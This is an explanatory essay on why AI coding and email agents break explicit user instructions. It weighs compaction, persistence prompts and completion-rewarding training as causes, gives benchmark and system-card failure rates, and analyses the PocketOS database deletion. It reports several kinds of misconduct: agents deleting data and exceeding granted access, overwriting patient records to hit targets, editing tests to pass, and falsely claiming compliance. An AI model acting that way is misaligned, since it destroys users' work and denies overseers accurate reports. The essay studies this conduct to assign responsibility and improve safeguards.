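An agent can break a rule that is still in its context. In another version of the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. It hadn't done this before compaction, so the summary probably contributed in some way other than omitting the rule. In one session they describe, the summary recast a request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional and spam emails. That goal, followed by a message to continue, makes deletion a natural next step even when the context also contains a rule against it.

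Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild a program without copying the original or going online, and found that some broke these rules before any compaction had taken place. The rules were still in context at that point, so losing them can't explain how the cheating started. The most likely explanation seems to be that the agents cheated to reach their goal, although the study didn't test this directly.

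Software can strengthen that pull. In another of Salle and colleagues' tests, the agent had to replicate a research paper. Whenever it replied without taking an action, the software sent it a message saying that it should take the next step and had plenty of time left. This is sensible when an agent gives up too early, but if a user has told the agent to stop and ask, the message contradicts that instruction.

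### When training rewards finished tasks

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a task is to make a program pass its tests without editing them, and the grader counts only the tests that pass. An attempt that edits the tests gets full marks, while one that follows the instruction and fails gets none. If enough tasks work this way, the model learns to put finishing the task ahead of following the instruction. A developer can prevent this by marking down violations, provided the grader detects them.

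It is hard to show that training caused a particular incident. The public facts about Lemkin's database and Yue's inbox don't show how much it contributed to either. Training may also affect whether a model's summaries keep the prohibitions it was given. Salle and colleagues report that Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, has its model write summaries during reinforcement learning. Whether this teaches the model to preserve prohibitions presumably depends on whether breaking them lowers the score.

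### False assumptions about what an action affects

Sometimes an agent breaks an instruction because it has made a wrong assumption about what its command will do. Suppose a user tells an agent never to touch customer data, then asks it to empty a test folder that is actually a shortcut to the live customer data. The agent destroys that data by carrying out a request that seemed safe. Whoever set up the misleading folder is partly responsible, and the case against the agent's makers is stronger if the agent could easily have checked where the shortcut led.

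A false assumption may explain how much damage an agent did without explaining why it disobeyed. If the Replit agent assumed the shared database held only test data, that would explain why it deleted live records, but not why it broke Lemkin's freeze, which prohibited any change.

### Instructions the user can't see

An agent's context usually begins with text from the provider. Anthropic's *Изучите контекстное окно*, the Russian version of its guide to Claude Code's context window, includes a simulated session that opens with 4,200 tokens of core instructions. A note beside them reads "Always loaded first. You never see it." Most such text is probably harmless or helpful, but a hidden instruction to finish work without interrupting the user would conflict with a user's request to approve each step, and the user wouldn't know about the conflict.

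A user can't easily confirm that hidden instructions overrode their own. Dennis Kennedy, who blogs about legal technology, gave ChatGPT a closed list of sources for a news briefing, noticed it checking others and asked why. Its reply, which he reprinted in Legal Tech Monitor's *The Door in the Hallway*, suggested that hidden instructions might have favoured current and complete answers over his limits. That is possible, but ChatGPT wrote the explanation after he challenged it and quoted no such instruction.

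### What a confession is worth

After Yue killed the processes, she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act until she approved. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question restated the instruction, so the model could have given that answer whether or not the original had survived. The answer therefore doesn't disprove her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction, even though the two conflict if the answer is taken literally.

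The same weakness affects confessions in general. A model generates a confession as it does any other text, but from a context that now includes an accusation. That context may also include its earlier commands, but not a record of the computation that made them probable. An upset user makes an apology a likely reply. People often say that they panicked, so a model trained on human writing can plausibly produce "I panicked" whatever caused the deletion. Lemkin had asked his agent for its apology, which Goedecke describes in *Do not yell at the language model* as a grovelling letter to Replit's support team.

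Random sampling also makes an agent's explanations of its actions less reliable. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model may describe its own capabilities slightly differently each time someone asks the same question. If an agent answers "I panicked" once and "I misread the instruction" the next time, an investigator has no good reason to prefer the first answer.

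In the compaction experiments, Chen changed one part of the agent's context, kept the rest the same and measured whether the behaviour changed. This gives stronger evidence than asking the agent why it broke the rule. Investigators could test a confession in a similar way, by putting Yue's question to agents whose summaries had definitely lost the instruction. If those agents also claimed to remember it, her agent's answer would be no evidence of the cause.

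An agent's confession can still be a useful lead. The Replit agent named the database command it had run, which gave investigators something to look for in the records. Text that an agent writes before it acts is usually more informative than an apology, because that text was in the model's context when it generated the command. But the text may omit what led the model to generate that command.

### What the logs can show

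The best single record is the exact context the model had when it produced the forbidden command. The chat window may still show an instruction that the model no longer has. Investigators also need the earlier conversation, because errors in a summary are "not detectable from the compacted context alone", according to *Beyond Compaction* (2026). OpenClaw's current documentation, *Compaction*, states that the full history stays on disk and that the software logs when compaction starts and finishes. With records like these, someone in Yue's position could check whether the instruction disappeared before the first deletion.

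The likely cause of a missing instruction depends on the product. GitHub states that its Copilot command-line agent keeps the user's original instructions alongside the summary, so a missing instruction there would probably result from a software fault. In a product that relies on the summary alone, the loss could be an ordinary result of the design. A provider that runs the agent on its own servers may also be the only party with the full context, including hidden instructions, in which case the user has to rely on the provider to disclose evidence against itself.

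More than one of these causes can contribute to the same incident:

| Cause | What it looks like in the logs | Whose decision it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing enforced the instruction | The instruction is in the context, the model produces the forbidden command, and the software runs it | The agent provider, or a user who switched off a check |
| The instruction dropped out | The earlier conversation contains it, but the summary and the model's later input don't | The agent provider, or a user who chose the summary settings |
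| The goal outweighed it | The instruction is in the context beside a strong goal or a message to keep going | Whoever wrote the goal or the message; the model developer if the model often fails this way |
| Training rewarded finishing | No single log shows it; the same model breaks limits to finish tasks across many products | The model developer |
| The agent made a false assumption | Text before the command names a different target, or a smaller effect, than the command had | Whoever set up the misleading system; the model developer or agent provider if the agent skipped an easy check |
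| A hidden instruction conflicted with it | The full context contains a provider's direction that pulls against the user's | The agent provider |

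## How often it happens, and what a user is entitled to expect

The best evidence of how often AI agents disobey explicit instructions comes from controlled tests and developers' own figures, both of which take a little arithmetic to interpret. We can't estimate the rate from the cause of a single case or from complaints on Reddit, although the share of those complaints that concerned disobedience fell over time.

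### Small rates and clean records

Suppose an agent has a probability p of breaking an instruction on any one task. The chance that it completes n independent tasks without breaking an instruction is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it breaks at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, that chance over 100 tasks is 63%.

Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks every working day gives it about 5,000 a year. If the agent departs from instructions once per 1,000 tasks, that person should expect about five departures a year. The rate would have to be about one in 100,000 to keep the chance of any departure in the year below 5%.

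A clean record also only limits how high the departure rate, p, could be. If an agent has completed n tasks without a departure, we can rule out any value of p that would have made such a record, say, less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n. So 300 clean runs still allow a true rate of 1%, and showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs, which a large provider might manage but a customer can't.

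Both formulas assume the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, recorded no violations by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 80 runs. But the runs were 40 scenarios in two wordings each, and a model that behaves well with one wording will probably behave well with the other. They therefore counted 40 scenarios and put the upper limit on the failure rate at 8.81%. By the same method, which is slightly stricter than 3/n, 80 independent runs would have given a limit of about 4.5%.

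Failures also cluster around particular conditions. Summer Yue's clean runs on her toy inbox, for example, were a poor guide to how the agent would handle her real one. Clustering makes the chance of at least one failure lower than the formula gives, but more failures happen together. If a bad update has a 1% chance of breaking all of the next 100 tasks and otherwise breaks none, the chance of any failure is 1% rather than 63%, but a failure would affect all 100 tasks. An update can also make an old record irrelevant, so 300 clean runs on last month's model are weak evidence about this month's.

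### When the task requires breaking the rule

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they can't finish a task without breaking a rule. They built seven fictional organisations, including a payments company and a university, with staff directories, internal documents and chat messages. In each of 97 scenarios, a user assigns an ordinary task and leaves. One scenario involves paying out a research grant that needs two signatures and has only one. The people who could approve an exception are away, and the agent can't contact them. It can either stop and report back or break the rule and finish.

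In one version of each scenario, the user stated the rule in the request. In another, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. A control version had no rule and permitted the action. Lee and colleagues ran the versions that had a rule both normally and under what they call persistence. Under persistence, the agent's opening instructions told it to finish the job, the user's request ended with a sentence that included "don't stop until it's fully done", and if the agent stopped early, the software sent it back to work up to six times, with messages labelled as not coming from the user. A program scored each run by checking whether the agent had changed what the rule protected, regardless of what the agent said it had done.

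Twelve open models, which anyone can download, completed a total of 13,968 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule, on average and for a selection of the models.

| Model | User stated the rule | User stated it, with persistence | Rule in a document | Rule in a document, with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% | 43.6% |
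| gpt-oss-120b | 12.9% | 15.5% | 64.9% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17.0% | 23.2% | 64.9% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 12.4% | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 6.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The averages for document rules don't match any actual model, because the models fall into two groups. Without persistence, six models broke these rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in about 6% or fewer. An agent provider's choice of model can therefore matter more than anything the user writes. GLM 5.3 never broke a rule that the user had stated, but that result is based on only 97 scenarios, so the true rate could still be around 3%.

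The rate also varied with the kind of rule. In runs without persistence, no agent broke a user's rule against weakening a security control or skipping an approval procedure, but agents broke 13.7% of rules against sending protected data outside the organisation. The scenarios for each kind of rule differed in other ways, such as whether the software offered an emergency option, so the subject of the rule may not explain the gap.

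A rule in a document is still an explicit instruction if the organisation had the authority to set it. The agents had generally seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used one of the organisation's tools. Lee and colleagues had a language model review a sample of the transcripts, and in 87 of 98 such violations the agent had written the rule down before acting. The most common reason agents gave for going ahead was the user's goal.

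Lee and colleagues conclude that agents follow rules more reliably when the rules are part of the user's instructions than when they appear in a document. Their software may also have contributed to the gap. When a conversation grew long, it summarised the earlier part but kept the first message intact, which contained the user's rule but not the document's. This probably explains little of the gap, because a typical run was fairly short and the agents had usually written down the document's rule. Either way, a company can't assume that an agent will follow its handbook as reliably as it follows a sentence in the request.

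Persistence increased violations in 21 of 24 combinations of model and rule position, and 14 of the increases were statistically significant. In half of the cases where a model broke the rule only with persistence, it did so before the software first sent it back to work. Sending the label without an instruction to continue made no significant difference in 23 of the 24 combinations, so the instruction to finish seems to cause most of the effect. In a commercial product, the provider often writes that instruction, so text that users never see could nearly double the rate at which an agent breaks their rules.

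Agents also falsely claimed compliance in their final reports on 60 of the 178 reviewed violations that occurred only with persistence. In one of the 60, the user had told gpt-oss-120b that a public status update needed a colleague's approval. The agent published it without approval, which notified 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that it was still a draft. A user who relies on an agent's own reports will therefore underestimate how often it fails.

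### Why these are not everyday rates

Every Unfinished-Bench scenario with a rule puts that rule in conflict with the goal, but most everyday tasks involve no such conflict. If one task in 50 did, agents would break a rule because of a conflict about once in 1,000 tasks at the average rate for rules the user stated, and about once in 115 at the rate for rules in documents, with persistence. Nobody knows how often such conflicts arise, and agents also break instructions for other reasons, such as a false assumption about what a command will do.

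The test setting also gave the agents unusually little help. A real agent can often ask someone, and a real payment system may block a payment that lacks the second signature. But Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models and only one piece of agent software. They used prompts to make the agents persistent and did not test models that developers had trained to keep going on long tasks, and those models may behave worse.

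Li and colleagues tested proprietary models too, in a benchmark they have since updated with newer ones. The agents' opening instructions gave them ethical, legal or safety rules, and the user's request gave them a performance target. In one scenario, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to invite 50 eligible patients a day but could find only 30. An agent running on Minimax-M2.7 treated 25 ineligible patients' lab results as probable data errors and overwrote them with qualifying values. Across 12 models, the share of runs with a serious violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok-4.20, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 21.2%.

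Li and colleagues say the benchmark can't estimate how often incidents happen in deployment, but it can compare models on the same scenarios. Current models had a higher violation rate than their predecessors in four product families and a lower rate in five. A user therefore can't safely assume that the newest version of a model will follow instructions better than the last one.

### Rules the agent has to look for

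The agents in Unfinished-Bench nearly always found the document with the rule because the task pointed to it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested agents without such a pointer. Many open-source projects, which let anyone propose changes to their code, now have rules about contributions written with AI. Some ban these contributions, while others require contributors to disclose the AI's help or run certain checks. Yang and colleagues gave four coding agents 106 real problems from 49 such projects and left the rules where the projects had put them.

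Excluding rules that the software loaded automatically, the agents opened the relevant file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). No agent declined to contribute to a project that banned AI contributions. Putting the ban's exact wording in a file that the agents loaded automatically produced three refusals in 30 runs from GPT-5.5 and none from the other models. When the researchers told each agent afterwards which rule it had broken and asked it to fix its submission, the best of the four agents withdrew its work in 23% of cases.

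The agents responded much better to rules that asked for an extra step. After the same kind of feedback, between 90% and 100% ran the required checks, and between 55% and 97% correctly disclosed the AI's help. An agent can add a disclosure and still finish the job, but it has to give up the job to obey a ban. This fits the idea that a strong goal can outweigh an instruction, although here the user had asked for the contribution and somebody else had banned it. The samples were small. Yang and colleagues note that no refusals in 30 runs is consistent with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6%, so the result doesn't show that the agents never refuse.

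*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined acts nobody had asked for, such as changing unrelated files. Most of these aren't disobedience, and the models are older, but the results show how much the surrounding software matters. When asked to run or test code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup in 53% of cases with agent software called OpenHands and 11% with another called smolagents. A model developer's failure rate may therefore not apply to a product that someone else builds on the model.

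Do and colleagues also tried adding written rules to the prompt. The average rate across all kinds of misbehaviour went from 12.77% to 13.02% with smolagents and from 18.19% to 17.04% with OpenHands. Narrower tools, combined with rules that the software selected for each task, cut the rates to 6.11% and 12.31%. This suggests that a provider can't meet its duty to customers just by adding more advice to the prompt. A specific prohibition might still help, since the written rules in the study were general advice, such as to inspect relevant files first.

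### What developers report about their own models

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and respects warnings. It also includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulating OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Simulating ordinary work can give a better estimate of how often a model misbehaves in everyday use than tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, although OpenAI's engineers are not typical users.

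TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT’s GPT-6.2 to see if it could handle a change* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, followed instructions in 78.1% of particularly challenging prompts, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. The newer model therefore still failed on more than one in five of these prompts. The figures also cover answers in ChatGPT, not actions by an agent, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent would delete a file it had been told to keep.

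An earlier model, GPT-5.5, has figures that measure agents' actions more directly. *GPT 5.5*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reports from the model's system card that unexpected deletions had fallen by about two-thirds since GPT-5.2-Codex. The model scored about 94% on a general test of asking for confirmation, and almost 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes messages. If 94% held in practice and the cases were independent, an agent that should ask 20 times would have a 71% chance of failing to do so at least once. The near-100% figure for payments is therefore much more reassuring than the general one.

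A newer model can also be worse at staying within its instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes tests in which the model carried on without asking permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and didn't accurately report what it had done. Neither article gives a rate for these failures, so it isn't clear how far the model fell short of OpenAI's standard.

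Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Persistence had a similar effect in Unfinished-Bench, though there the pressure came from prompts. A customer who complains that an agent gives up too easily may therefore be asking for a change that makes disobedience more likely.

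A developer's assurance can conflict with the results of an outside test. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the model it did release, that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. These findings could both be true, because a model can improve at everyday coding and get worse in a cybersecurity test. To judge whether an agent stays within its limits, a user needs to know which limits the developer tested.

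Honest reporting is a separate problem. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Users might therefore find it harder to notice when an agent breaks instructions, even if it does so no more often than its predecessor.

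### Predicting failure and being entitled to better

In arguments about these rates, "expect" can mean either to predict something or to consider it owed. A landlord whose tenant has paid late all year may predict another late payment and still be entitled to the rent on the first of the month. When Jason Lemkin wrote that his agent's apology came with no guarantee of future compliance, he was predicting more disobedience, but he wasn't giving up his claim to a product that did what he told it.

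The high failure rates in some benchmarks don't, by themselves, show that users should put up with the failures. If users were entitled only to the performance they could predict, a provider could reduce its obligations by failing so often that nobody was surprised any more.

What a user can predict affects what they ought to do. Suppose an agent has overwritten the wrong file three times in one afternoon, and its user then lets it work on the only copy of a contract, which it also overwrites. The provider still owes the user a better product, but the user had good reason to make a copy first and shares responsibility for the loss.

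A user can reasonably expect an agent to fail no more often, and no more destructively, than its provider led people to believe, but is not entitled to one that never fails, because nobody can supply one. Whatever the failure rate, the user can also fairly expect the agent not to report that it followed an instruction it broke.

### Whether users accept the risk

Providers can argue that the user knew the agent was probabilistic and chose to use it anyway to save time or money. On this view, the user accepted the risk that the agent would break an instruction, and people who knowingly take a risk for their own benefit can't fairly make someone else bear the loss.

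The argument works well against, say, a programmer who installs an experimental agent, reads that it sometimes deletes files, runs it without a backup and then complains when it deletes one. It is much weaker when the user knew only that the agent could fail. Someone who accepts a risk of one in 100,000 hasn't accepted a risk of one in ten, and someone who accepts that an agent may write a bad paragraph hasn't accepted that it may email the paragraph to every client. Some users also have little choice, because their employer requires them to use the agent.

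Knowing that a product can fail doesn't excuse its maker for every failure. Drivers know that brakes can fail and drive anyway, but we still hold a manufacturer responsible for brakes that fail because of bad design or careless production.

The comparison with brakes has limits. Brakes have one job, engineers can test them under known conditions, and a failure usually leaves a faulty part to examine. An agent has to follow many different kinds of instructions, and it can break one without any part having malfunctioned. We also don't blame the manufacturer when a driver ignores a warning light for a month. And we expect much less of some fallible products. If a weather service forecasts a 10% chance of rain and it rains, we don't blame the service.

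The weather service gave the probability and left people to plan around it, while a car manufacturer invites drivers to trust their lives to the brakes without a backup. An agent is like the forecast if its provider publishes a realistic failure rate and tells people to keep copies, but much more like the brakes if the provider invites them to hand over their live data and stop watching. Whether a user has accepted the risk therefore depends on the failure rate the provider disclosed, the promises it made in its advertising, and who was in a position to know about the danger.

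### The failure rate the provider disclosed

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives a user almost no information about how often an agent will break an instruction or what happens when it does. To plan sensibly, a user needs the rate for the whole product on similar tasks, with some indication of how serious the failures are. Suppose a provider discloses that its agent goes beyond its instructions about once in 1,000 tasks, nearly always in ways the user can undo. A business that runs 5,000 tasks a year can prepare for about five such failures and has little ground for complaint if they occur. If the true rate is one in 50, the business will face about 100 failures a year, a much greater risk than the one it accepted.

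The effect of a disclosure also depends on who could be expected to read it. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi concluded from that model's system card that GPT-5.6 Sol had an "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions". A company that builds an agent on the model should read the card and add safeguards. Someone who uses that company's app to sort invoices may not know which model it runs on. The model developer's warning then strengthens the case against the agent provider and barely weakens the user's claim.

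### What the product's advertising promised

Mark Burgess's *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes advertised promises the main test. It applies Promise Theory, a framework for analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions. The theory's basic rule is that no part can make a promise on behalf of another. The part that receives an offer decides whether to accept it, so responsibility tends to fall on the receiver. The model is responsible for its reply to a prompt, the agent software for acting on the reply, and the agent's owner, ultimately, for the agent.

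Burgess argues that users, who are last in this chain, take on responsibility for safe use when they accept a product's terms, though he concedes that they often do so with little thought. In his view, the provider unavoidably remains responsible only for serious bugs. If a tool doesn't meet a user's expectations, which may be mistaken, the user is still responsible unless the tool made less than its best effort to work as advertised. He allows that the blame could shift if those who operate or supply the agent were negligent.

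This rightly stops users from claiming promises that nobody made. But a receiver can refuse only what it knows about, and Lemkin didn't know his agent had access to live data, so he couldn't refuse that access. "Best effort" is also hard to apply to a model. If an agent breaks 5% of the prohibitions in a certain situation, it isn't clear whether that shows a lack of effort or is simply how the product works. It seems better to judge the company's effort by whether it tested that situation and what it did about the result.

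Burgess's account of promises also seems to help users more than his conclusion does. He allows for implicit promises and gives the example of a door handle, whose shape and position promise that it will open the door. By the same reasoning, a product that customers direct in plain English implicitly promises that prohibitions will have an effect, though not that the agent will obey them perfectly. A provider that knows its agent often ignores a certain kind of prohibition would break that promise by saying nothing.

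Explicit promises vary in how much they commit a provider to. A provider can truthfully claim that a model follows instructions better than the last one even if it still fails often. Replit's claim to be "the safest place for vibe coding" is vaguer than a number, but it invites customers to worry less about safety. Even a rare failure can break a specific promise. If a provider advertises that its agent always asks before spending money, one payment in 10,000 made without asking breaks that promise. If another provider sells an experimental agent and says plainly that it spends without asking once in 50 payments, its users have a weaker complaint when it does so, even though the agent is much worse, because the provider has broken no promise. Disclaimers in the contract may change what either provider's users can recover in law, but a provider can't fairly attract customers with an advertised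 promise and then rely on small print that withdraws it.

### Who was in a position to know

If an agent departs from instructions in one of every 1,000 tasks, a user who has run 100 tasks has only about a 10% chance of having seen it happen. A provider whose customers run a million tasks a month will have about 1,000 cases in that month's records. The provider may have to search for them, given how often agents in Unfinished-Bench falsely reported compliance, but unlike the user, it has the records to search.

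Model developers can find some problems before any customer is at risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out a plan for using a new model inside the company, which includes testing its alignment and closely monitoring its behaviour. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's scope problems through its own tests. If it had released the model anyway and not disclosed them, it could hardly have argued that customers accepted a danger only OpenAI knew about.

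The developer knows most about a failure but also has a commercial interest in playing it down. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects to leaving it to a private company. His concern is with releasing dangerous products, but it also applies to failure rates. Customers can trust a published rate more if someone outside the company has checked it.

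Users know other things that the model provider doesn't, such as which folder holds the only copy of something, or that the agent has already ignored them twice that morning. Agent providers are in between. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI advises developers to have the model make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but check in before destructive or irreversible actions. An agent provider that followed the advice to keep working but left out the check would know about a danger that its customers couldn't see.

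The argument that the user accepted the risk is much stronger against Yue than against Lemkin. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Replit had told Lemkin how often its agent failed. Replit's advertising encouraged him to feel safe, and the company knew how its own databases were connected. His earlier trouble with the agent gave him reason to expect more false records and broken instructions, but not to expect that it could reach live data. Yue knew far more than most people about how such systems fail because of her job. The argument against her is still incomplete, because if she was right about the cause, she hadn't foreseen that the software would discard her instruction.

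## Who could have prevented the harm

The user, the agent provider, the model developer and the infrastructure provider can usually each do something to stop an agent from causing harm, but it takes some of them much more effort than others. An April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses, shows these differences clearly. A different company filled each of the four roles, and two of the companies published accounts of the incident.

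### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to Friday, April 24. Cursor, Anysphere's coding agent, was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

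Some login details didn't match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do that it needed a token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent it with a one-line request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions, and Railway's software deleted the volume, which held the live customer database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

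Railway's backups of the volume disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Sunday he announced that it had. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that the restoration took 30 minutes, according to both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. That time is counted from when Cooper's team contacted Crane, so it shows how hard the repair was rather than how long the customers waited. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*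 that the company also keeps off-site disaster backups, and that the API call had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than it seemed on Saturday. But we should judge precautions by the harm people could foresee, and nobody at PocketOS knew about the backups.

### Whose rule the agent cited

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, its reply began with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" in quotation marks. It also cited "system rules" against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a set of cautionary tales from an accountancy body, says the agent swore at Crane, but the quotation marks suggest it was repeating a rule.

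Crane writes that the rules were consistent with both Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules, but he doesn't say which sentence came from which source. The git rule sounds like general advice from a provider, and the rule against guessing sounds like something a frustrated customer wrote, but this is speculation. The source matters because a rule from Cursor would show what the provider had foreseen, while a rule from PocketOS would show what the user had ordered.

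Git is a tool that tracks changes to code. The rule's two examples were a force push, which can overwrite the history that other programmers share, and a hard reset, which discards unsaved changes. The rule's wording didn't cover a request to Railway's API, which isn't a git command, but its purpose probably did. Anyone who forbids an agent to destroy a few hours of code without asking would surely object to it destroying a customer database. The agent made this argument itself when it called the deletion "far worse than a force push".

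Still, whoever wrote the rule may have been thinking only about code. When an instruction's purpose covers an act but its wording doesn't, the act is weaker evidence of disobedience than a violation of Jason Lemkin's freeze, which prohibited any change. Crane later describes the Cursor rule as "don't run destructive operations", which is broader than the sentence he quotes.

The rule against guessing fits the incident better, because the agent confessed to guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. But its confession is weak evidence of the cause. Crane's simpler complaint, that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or given it that token to use, doesn't depend on either rule.

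### What each party left undone

PocketOS controlled where it kept the token, what the agent could reach on its machines and whether it had a recent copy of the database elsewhere. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete production volumes. That is a fair answer about the token, but a weaker one about the backups, because Railway's documentation stated that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." He calls this fact buried, but a company whose customers can't operate without its database should probably have looked for it or kept a copy with another firm.

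A legal commentary published by Mondaq adds that the agent's configuration didn't require a person to approve irreversible commands. Crane's post doesn't give his approval settings, so it isn't clear whether he switched off a check or never had one that would have applied. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that Crane was also criticized. He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected."

Cursor controlled the instructions its product gave the model and decided which actions needed approval. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He also says that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug" after an agent kept running commands even though its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING." If so, Cursor knew that its agent could keep running commands after a user told it to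 stop.

Cursor's users had also reported destructive commands. In *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes asking the agent for the correct syntax for a command. The agent supplied it, then ran a hard reset that wiped out hours of work, which the user recovered within 30 minutes. The user had allowed the agent to run commands without asking, and remembered once writing something like "Do not run destructive commands" in a settings box that had since disappeared. Lists of allowed and blocked commands remained, but the user found them too narrow. Another forum member replied, "That's honestly user error." But Cursor shares responsibility, because it offered the setting and could expect people to use it.

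A list of blocked commands might not have saved PocketOS either. The agent sent its request with curl, a program that developers routinely use for harmless web requests. Cursor's software would have needed to detect that the agent was using a credential from an unrelated file, or that the request contained an instruction to delete a volume. Such a check is harder to build than a block on a command's name, but Cursor was much better placed to build it than any of its customers. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement about the incident from Cursor or Anthropic. Leib reports that ABC News had asked both for comment.

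Anthropic could have trained the model to stop and report when it lacked access, instead of looking for another way in. Such training would help every product built on the model, though it would only make these workarounds less likely. Anthropic didn't know about PocketOS's token or how Railway's API worked. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic together as the system's alleged developers. This obscures an important difference between them. Cursor's software ran between the model's output and the computer, so it could have stopped the command from running whatever the model produced.

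Railway decided what each token could do and whether customers could undo a deletion. Someone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API was immediate. Railway had a warning on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, when antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API call and losing production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The customer doesn't mention an AI agent, so this was a danger for people too.

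In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted a fully permission API token". But according to Crane, nobody had granted the agent that token. Abdelwahab concedes more, writing that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easiest to create one with more access than the work required. The deletion request carried a valid token, and the problem was that this token allowed far too much. Mondaq is therefore wrong to call the request "unauthenticated".

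Within about a week, Railway had given API deletions the same 48-hour recovery window. It opened its announcement, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), by admitting that one command "shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". The fix may not always work smoothly. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer reports attaching a deleted volume to a service during the recovery window but being unable to open its files. This is only one report, but it's a good reason to test a recovery feature before relying on it.

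### Which precautions are worth their cost

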